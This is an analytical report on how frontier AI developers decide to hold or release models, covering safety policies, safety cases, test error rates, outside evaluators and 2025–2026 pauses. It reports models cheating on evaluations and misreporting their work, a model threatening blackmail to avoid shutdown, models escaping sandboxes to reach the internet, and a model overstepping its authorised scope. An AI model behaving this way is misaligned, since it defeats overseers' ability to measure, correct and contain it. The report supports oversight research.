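The two studies are compatible because METR recorded whether a policy contained conditions for a halt, while Stelling and colleagues examined how much freedom the wording left. xAI, for example, is one of METR's nine, but its policy describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement. Some discretion is reasonable when nobody knows which tests will prove reliable, but an outsider who reads "may consider" can't tell in advance whether a failed test will lead to a hold, or show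 afterwards that the company broke its word.

Both studies also describe the policies as they stood in 2025. Anthropic has since replaced its policy, and OpenAI has announced a replacement.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, is the clearest of the three about who decides. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans. They must then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. The board and the trust must themselves approve the report when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

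OpenAI spreads responsibility over more bodies. Its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it is released to outside customers. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the conclusions, so it is unclear whether the group examines every decision. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may also oversee them. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned something similar, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI did not.

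The policies differ most on what requires a company to hold a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous ability. The company does not deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level it needs safeguards even during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. These are real release rules, but how strict they are depends on what "sufficiently" means. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic welcomed the clearer structure of the 2025 text but objected that the parts on safeguards do not specify how sure the company must be that they work. The critic concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

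Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. METR counts it among the policies that set conditions for halting both deployment and development.

Anthropic now commits to delay in only two scenarios, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It must then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic must delay until its own are at least as good. Neither scenario covers a race against a capable rival with weak safeguards, a gap that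 reflects competitive pressure.

The announcement that Anthropic had met its research threshold therefore did not trigger an automatic hold. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company's chief executive wrote that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. In April, Anthropic had added a sentence to the policy confirming that it could still pause in cases the policy does not cover. A voluntary pause can be as strict as one required by a rule, but the company can end it whenever it chooses.

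Each company would treat Heron differently. OpenAI could not release a model to customers if it crossed the "High" threshold for cyber abilities and had a broken classifier. Google DeepMind's framework also covers cyber threats. Anthropic's policy lists four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. None is specifically about hacking, so the policy would not require Anthropic to hold Heron, although the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could still order a hold.

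All three companies give some attention to internal deployment. Anthropic's public risk reports, due every three to six months, must cover an internal model if it could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than the models in earlier reports. Any model that carries out large-scale research with full autonomy qualifies automatically. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis, and staff may already be using the model by then. Anthropic conducts a separate internal review before deployment. OpenAI requires a review before internal use, and since the summer of 2026 it has monitored all internal deployments in which models use tools. Google DeepMind has thresholds for AI research and for misalignment, two risks that can arise before any customer has access.

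Exceptions receive the least attention. METR's list of nine common elements does not include a procedure for granting them. Anthropic's policy has no waiver clause, but the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", and the board can change the text after consulting the trust. An exception would therefore have to be made by interpreting or amending the policy. Anthropic must publish each new version by the date it takes effect, but interpretations are harder to see from outside. The main checks on them are an anonymous reporting channel for staff and a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were good.

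OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the oldest of the three companies' current policies. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. The November blog post describes stricter practice, but it is a weaker basis for a release rule than a policy with numbered versions.

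OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the company's official framework under California's law on frontier AI and its public summary under the European Union's code of practice. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore be harder for a regulator to enforce. When the new framework appeared, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation, including for internal practices that go beyond the law.

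### Safety cases

A release rule bases the decision on whether a model passed certain tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. The developer begins with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. If a necessary claim fails or lacks evidence, the argument for release fails. The default is therefore to hold the model, provided someone has the authority to reject the safety case.

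Stelling and colleagues list three common kinds of argument for frontier AI: the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, safeguards would prevent the harm, or the model is unlikely to attempt it. Heron's developer can no longer make the first argument, because the model broke into 15 networks. The third does not help much either, because the main worry is that people will misuse Heron. The developer therefore has to rely on safeguards, and needs to show that the classifier stops dangerous requests, that monitoring catches what the classifier misses and that thieves can't take the weights. The outside testers refuted the claim about the classifier, and the exit criterion in effect requires new evidence on that point.

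Anthropic's reports already look much like safety cases. The section on misaligned AI in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rests on eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that severe, undetected misalignment that shows up everywhere is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence together support that claim, but each is weaker on its own, and two suggest only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

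Several modest pieces of evidence that a model is safe can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent. Suppose each of four lines of evidence halves the chance of a hidden fault. Together they cut it to a sixteenth if they are independent, but they may only halve it if all four would miss the same fault. Laying out the argument in numbered claims lets a reviewer look for such shared gaps, which a single verdict would hide.

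Developers can also apply safety cases to training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, so it acts in the world, or in a copy of it, long before release. The proposed guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

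The technical part of such a case might begin with the claim that a model in training can't reach the internet. OpenAI's November post describes relevant evidence, which is that the company isolates models in restricted environments on virtual machines, cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. If an attempt succeeded, the claim would be false and, under a strict rule, the training run would stop.

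In its September proposal, OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices. It acknowledged that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before. By November, the company listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

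The developer writes the safety case and usually wants to release the model, so the choice of reviewer matters a lot. In its own policy, Anthropic now asks for strong arguments instead of fixed lists of safeguards, and it accepts that companies may differ widely on what makes a good argument. Anthropic concluded that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which arguments are adequate.

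The flexibility of a safety case is a drawback after a failed test. Heron's team could revise its argument and say that the flaw in the classifier hardly matters because monitoring would catch the attackers anyway. The team might be right, but the release rule would still block the launch, whereas under a safety case alone the launch would depend on whether the reviewer found the argument convincing. A developer can keep some of the strengths of both by requiring a full safety case and naming in advance a few tests that the model must pass regardless of the argument.

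## How good must the evidence be, and who checks it?

A release rule depends on test results, and a test can be wrong in two ways. It can miss a danger, so that the developer releases a model that may cause the harm the standard is meant to prevent. It can also wrongly flag a safe model, which delays a useful product and, if it happens often, gives people a reason to ignore the rule.

### The two errors in numbers

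Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 models take the same test and 50 of them (5 percent) are over a danger threshold. The test catches 80 percent of those 50 and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 950. It therefore flags 40 dangerous models and misses 10, and it flags 95 safe models and clears 855.

Ten of the 865 cleared models are dangerous (about 1.2 percent), compared with 40 of the 135 held models (about 30 percent). About 70 percent of the holds are therefore unnecessary, even though the test is right about almost 90 percent of all models. Safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones that even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

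If hurried or poorly designed testing halves the catch rate to 40 percent, the test finds 20 of the 50 dangerous models and misses 30. In the last row of the table, the developer instead keeps the original test but holds back models at a lower score.

| Illustrative test | Models held, out of 1,000 | Share of held models that are dangerous | Share of cleared models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
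| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 135 | 30% | 1.2% |
| Weak testing: catches 40%, wrongly flags 10% | 115 | 17% | 3.4% |
| Lower cutoff: catches 95%, wrongly flags 25% | 285 | 17% | 0.35% |

Weak testing almost triples the danger among cleared models, but it also leads to fewer holds and smoother launches, so someone who watched only the launches might conclude that the models had become safer. The share of false alarms is also a poor measure of safety, because it is the same for the weak test and the cautious one, even though the weak test lets through twelve times as many dangerous models.

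Nobody can fill in this table for real frontier models, because developers release only a few each year and the true answer for each is usually unknown. Researchers can estimate a catch rate by giving testers a model with a deliberately hidden ability and seeing whether they find it, but a hidden ability may be easier or harder to find than one that arose naturally.

### Why thresholds need a safety margin

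A developer that cares about both errors should hold a model well before it is more likely than not to be dangerous. Let *p* be the chance, given the test result, that the model is over the threshold. Let *D* be the cost of releasing a dangerous model and *H* the cost of holding a safe one. Releasing the model has an expected cost of *p* × *D*, and holding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *H*. Holding is the better choice when

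*p* > *H* / (*H* + *D*)

If releasing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the developer should hold a model back whenever the probability *p* that it is dangerous is above 1/20, or 5 percent. If releasing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent.

A developer can turn this chance into a test score. Heron, the fictional model from the previous section, becomes dangerous when it can break into 12 of 20 test networks. Suppose the test has a typical random error (a standard deviation) of three networks, and that every level of ability near the threshold seemed equally likely before the test. A score of exactly 12 then leaves a 50 percent chance that Heron's true ability is 12 or more. To bring that chance down to 5 percent, the score has to be 1.645 standard deviations lower, or about 5 networks, so the cutoff is 7. Heron's developer also expects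 new tools to add two networks before the next test, so it lowers the cutoff to 5 and starts its full assessment once Heron reaches that score.

The safety margin grows with the error in the test, the severity of the harm and the time until the next test. Better tests allow a smaller margin, so developers have a commercial reason to pay for them.

The weak point of the calculation is the ratio of *D* to *H*. Nobody knows the true ratio, and the developer's own ratio is lower because it bears most of the cost of a delay but perhaps only a tenth of the cost of a catastrophe. If the true ratio is 19, the developer's is 1.9, and it would hold a model only when *p* was above about 34 percent. Honest staff could reach that answer by counting only their employer's costs, which is one reason to have outsiders set the margin or at least check it.

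### A measurement too unstable to decide on

A margin of error is of little use if nobody can estimate its size. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

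GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same basic software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
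|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

Each way of scoring a cheating attempt has a flaw. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. If a release rule had required a hold above 50 hours, the model would have been cleared with cheating counted as failure, but held under either of the other two methods.

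METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on extrapolation from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but it depends on the developer's evidence and a projection. A release rule should treat a measurement this unstable as a missing result, because otherwise whoever chooses the scoring method can determine whether the model passes.

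METR also saw the model reason about the test environment. Models that recognise a test may act more carefully than they would in ordinary use or, in principle, hide an ability. Repeating the test doesn't correct this bias, because it affects every run. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI's monitoring to catch it. METR might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It thought that ordinary testing before release could not settle the question, and that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

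Tests can also exaggerate a danger. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute criticised many tests for "scheming", in which researchers look for signs that a model secretly works against its users or developers. The institute said many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* In one well-known example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. The researchers had deliberately closed off the model's other options until it did something harmful. They defended the method as a way to find out what a model might do under particular circumstances. That is a reasonable aim, but a test without a control condition doesn't show how often it would flag a safe model, so a developer can't use the result to set a cutoff.

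### What deadlines do to a review

Drug regulation provides some evidence about time pressure. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to decide most applications by a deadline. The deadline for an ordinary drug was at first twelve months and later ten, and the deadline for a priority drug was six months. A 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved in the two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times.

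Approvals clustered just before the deadlines, and those drugs later had more problems. The odds that a manufacturer withdrew the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high (95 percent confidence interval, 1.3 to 27.8). The odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high (1.2 to 20.5). The intervals are wide because few drugs have such problems.

FDA staff disputed the findings in a letter to the journal that July, arguing that the data contained errors. Carpenter and his colleagues revised the data in their reply but maintained that there was still an association. The original ratios are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect. In 2012, Carpenter and other co-authors again found higher rates of safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

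Neither study was an experiment. The FDA may approve straightforward drugs early and spend longer on difficult ones, which would have more problems with or without a deadline. It is also unclear how far the result applies to AI, where a launch date can be a few weeks away and is easier to move than a legal timetable. The studies give some support to a rule that fixes the time for testing and lets the launch date move. If the launch date is fixed instead, testers get whatever time remains, and if they catch fewer problems as a result, that is hard to notice before release.

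### What a regulator misses when it delegates

Regulators had certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a software system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees check compliance on the FAA's behalf. They know the aircraft well, but the manufacturer pays them. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated most of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing. Boeing made MCAS, a flight-control system, considerably more powerful during development, and a US House committee found in 2020 that the company had withheld important information about the system from the FAA. The committee also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of respondents who did this compliance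 work perceived potential "undue pressure".

This isn't a decisive argument against delegation. The FAA had delegated checks for decades while flying became much safer, and it would need far more engineers to do all the work itself. Congress tightened the system in December 2020 rather than abolishing it. But the FAA's full legal power to refuse the certificate did little good when its staff lacked an accurate account of the system they were approving. An AI regulator with a veto would have the same problem if it saw only what the developer chose to send.

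### Who checks frontier models?

Company staff know the most about a model because they can test it during training and look at records that no outsider receives. But they can also make mistakes that nobody inside the company corrects. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". The miscount could easily have been innocent, but it made the risk look smaller. METR also thought the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully.

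In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models that developers submit voluntarily. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, argued that CAISI's budget of $15 million was too small for reliable, systematic testing and called for at least $100 million a year. He also noted that a developer can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement at any time. CAISI can test models whose weights are public without the developer's cooperation, as it did for the critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that it published in September 2025.

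The UK AI Security Institute also depends on voluntary access to unreleased models and cannot block a release. In 2023 the British government gave the taskforce that became the institute £100 million, far more than CAISI's budget, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the £100 million was initial funding for research as well as testing. In late 2024 the institute and CAISI's predecessor published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and cautioned that their time and resources had been limited.

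METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and relies on donations, though AI companies let it use their models for free. The access they give it varies. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the finished model, its unedited reasoning, and a separate version without the usual safeguards. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on private information. METR said it had changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

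A lighter review followed in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. Reviewers working this way can find gaps in the company's argument, but they are unlikely to find evidence the company omitted.

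#### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI tried a limited version of this between 21 July and 11 August 2026, with one researcher from each of two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research. Soni and Mehraj reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the two could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

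Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data and some details of model design. METR may also describe the redactions in general terms and say whether it thinks they are justified.

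Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In the middle tier, evaluators see less but can still publish without approval. In the lowest tier, groups such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

| Who checks | Access | Time | Budget | Right to publish | Power over release |
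|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Widest, from training onwards | Continuous, but subject to launch dates | Set by the company | Company decides | Advisory, unless the company gives them a veto |
| CAISI | Models that developers submit, and open weights | By agreement with the developer | $15 million | Free for open weights, otherwise by agreement | None of its own |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers share | By agreement with the developer | £100 million at its start in 2023 | By agreement for private information | None |
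| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Model, raw reasoning and some company information | A single evaluation | Donations, with free access | OpenAI could block private information | None |
| Embedded pilot at OpenAI | Internal code, documents and some staff | Three weeks, two researchers | Paid for by neither METR's fees nor a regulator's budget | Broad summary, with redactions | None |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Similar to the company's own risk assessors | Ongoing, six METR staff | METR's donations, with office space and equipment from Anthropic | Without approval, apart from limited redactions | None |

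Anthropic compared its arrangement with the inspectors that bank regulators station inside the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had often been too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff could become too deferential as well. Unlike METR, which can only publish its findings, bank inspectors report to an agency that can order a bank to change its behaviour.

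Companies worry that embedded evaluators might take secrets to competitors. Public pressure may be enough to make a developer act on the evaluators' findings, but only if it takes effect before the model launches. A company could give the findings more force by committing in its release rule to hold a model until the evaluators have reported, or until someone has answered their objections.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement. WPXI reported that Amodei also wanted mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations they license. If developers choose and pay the licensed testers, some of the conflict of interest in the Boeing case would return. Sexton raised the same concern about a proposal for private verification companies, which could become rubber stamps for the firms that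 pay them.

Giving auditors more access won't help much if nobody knows what to measure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that it is too early to speak of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring it and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could check. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thought researchers can't develop such standards while they have to rely on other people's private judgement. Her objection applies less to narrower questions, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised or whether a classifier withstands a known attack.

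### METR's review inside Anthropic

METR's largest review to date, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. It shows that outsiders can learn a lot from deeper access but may be able to share little of it. The work began before the embedded programme and was separate from it, so the redaction terms were less favourable.

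METR's review of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and internal surveys and documents. It also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa noted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR therefore mainly checked records and the company's reasoning.

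METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

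METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimate came from informal Slack polls, and METR gave it little weight because someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, although its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the review.

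An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too imprecise to show whether Anthropic has reached the doubling in its threshold for automated research. The index and the threshold also don't measure exactly the same thing. But if the threshold had a safety margin, METR would not need to determine whether a doubling had occurred, because the chance of one was clearly far above 5 percent.

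The review also showed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. Its public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reported that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. People who read only the public report could not have known how close Anthropic thought it was to its own threshold.

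Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR could tell its readers only that the redactions mattered. The full report ran to about 100 pages, according to an extract quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. His second reason is serious, because publishing ways to speed up progress could add to the risk under review. A government body with secure access could check such evidence without publishing it, but it would need the staff and the budget.

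The review came late for a release decision. METR published its doubts about the models of 15 July nearly four months later, on 5 November. By then, Anthropic had finished training newer models that its own staff could use.

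## Which releases have been delayed, and what triggered the delay?

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic announced at least ten delays or restrictions between July 2025 and November 2026, counting each measure separately. Six of the ten mainly affected training or internal use rather than a public release. The companies made all ten decisions themselves, unlike the delay of GPT-5.6, which the US government requested.

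### OpenAI's open-weight model

In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, indefinitely delayed a model with open weights a week before its planned release. The company had already postponed it by a month. Altman wrote that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and did not know how long this would take, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek summary of an article by the American technology site. He cited no threshold or failed test. His main argument was that nobody can recall weights after their release.

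OpenAI delayed only the release, and planned to end the delay once it had finished tests that it did not describe. No published rule required the delay, which lasted a few weeks. kv.by's *OpenAI представила две ИИ-модели для систем безопасности*, a later article about adapted versions of the models, reports that OpenAI released the originals, named gpt-oss, in August.

Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay. Aidan Clark, who led the team, called the model's abilities phenomenal but wanted a model the company could be proud of in every respect. On the day of Altman's announcement, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open model that beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding benchmarks. This gave OpenAI a commercial reason to release its own model quickly, but perhaps also a reason to improve it first.

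### Astra and the August 2026 pause

OpenAI restricted Astra under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the framework's "Critical" level for cyber ability if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a complete new attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

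On 7 August 2026, OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, when it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in 2025, so the threshold was public before anyone tested Astra.

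Some Astra training and testing already met the new requirements and continued. Much of the rest was still on hold on 18 August while engineers moved it to more secure systems. They were moving safety and alignment work first.

By 1 September OpenAI was confident that Astra had crossed the threshold. The model had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers were in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did well on this test too, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened web browser and took control of a hardened operating system.

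The same announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), declared the safeguards good enough for release, 25 days after the restrictions began. The launch followed within days, with tighter limits on the model's cyber abilities. OpenAI offered two main kinds of evidence:

- Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
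- In tests with planted targets, modelled on the Hugging Face breach, Astra never attacked the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests.

These are large improvements. But the criterion for lifting the hold was that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI did not state a minimum figure. It therefore lifted the hold on Astra using its own judgement, although a published threshold had triggered it.

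The pause in reinforcement learning had a different cause, the Hugging Face breach in July, in which Astra played no part. Immediately afterward, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, including some training of Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety concerns.

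OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run longer because it wanted to run smaller experiments first, to study how the model behaved, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting its new security requirements in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

No capability threshold required this pause. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) presents it as part of an approach that went beyond the current framework. In a later post, OpenAI linked the pause to a general commitment to slow or stop work on any system it cannot sufficiently safeguard. The commitment sets no measurable trigger, so OpenAI had to decide when it applied.

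One precise rule in the August changes applies when OpenAI's monitoring finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. The system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This resembles the fictional Heron case, where missing evidence also led to a hold.

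### The September pause

In September, another OpenAI research model got online. OpenAI had meant to train it without internet access, but the model used a configuration error to reach another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

This time OpenAI paused both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The 30-minute rule may have required staff to stop the run in which the model escaped, but it did not require the wider pause, which OpenAI chose to make.

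OpenAI explained how it had ended the pause three weeks later, on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection. OpenAI then fixed them, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut models down.

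After a short hold on all frontier training, OpenAI resumed training without any internet access. It intends to withhold that access until it considers its safeguards adequate, and the restriction has no end date.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and Meta's Muse

On 28 September, during that pause, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. The model fell short of the company's own bar for safety and alignment. In internal tests, it tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking back, and it sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and reporting back to users, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

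OpenAI does not appear to have published a pass mark for any of these behaviours, but it could compare the new version with an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. Four weeks before, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it stayed within its authorised scope. The new version reportedly showed more deceptive behaviour, so it would have failed a rule that a new model must be no worse than the last, though OpenAI had not announced such a rule.

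According to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, Jain said the new model had still improved in some respects, such as avoiding work less often. A model that is more persistent in finishing tasks may also be more likely to overstep its instructions, which would fit Jain's remark that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. OpenAI gave no new release date and did not say what conditions would end the delay.

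In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model's launch over safety and security concerns. His statement doesn't establish which test the model failed, how long the delay was or what would end it. In August, Meta had disclosed that a Muse model broke into another company during a cybersecurity test. A "misconfiguration" during testing by a startup called Irregular had given the model internet access, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It is unclear whether this breach contributed to the delay.

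### Anthropic's four measures

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several kinds of delay in one essay, and some press reports treated them as one. The six-week delay applies to a model that Anthropic has not yet begun to train, but Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that Anthropic was delaying its latest model's release and that this gave researchers six more weeks. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* distinguished the training delay from the pause on releases.

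Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had raised the safety and security standard it requires before training a new generation. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continued.

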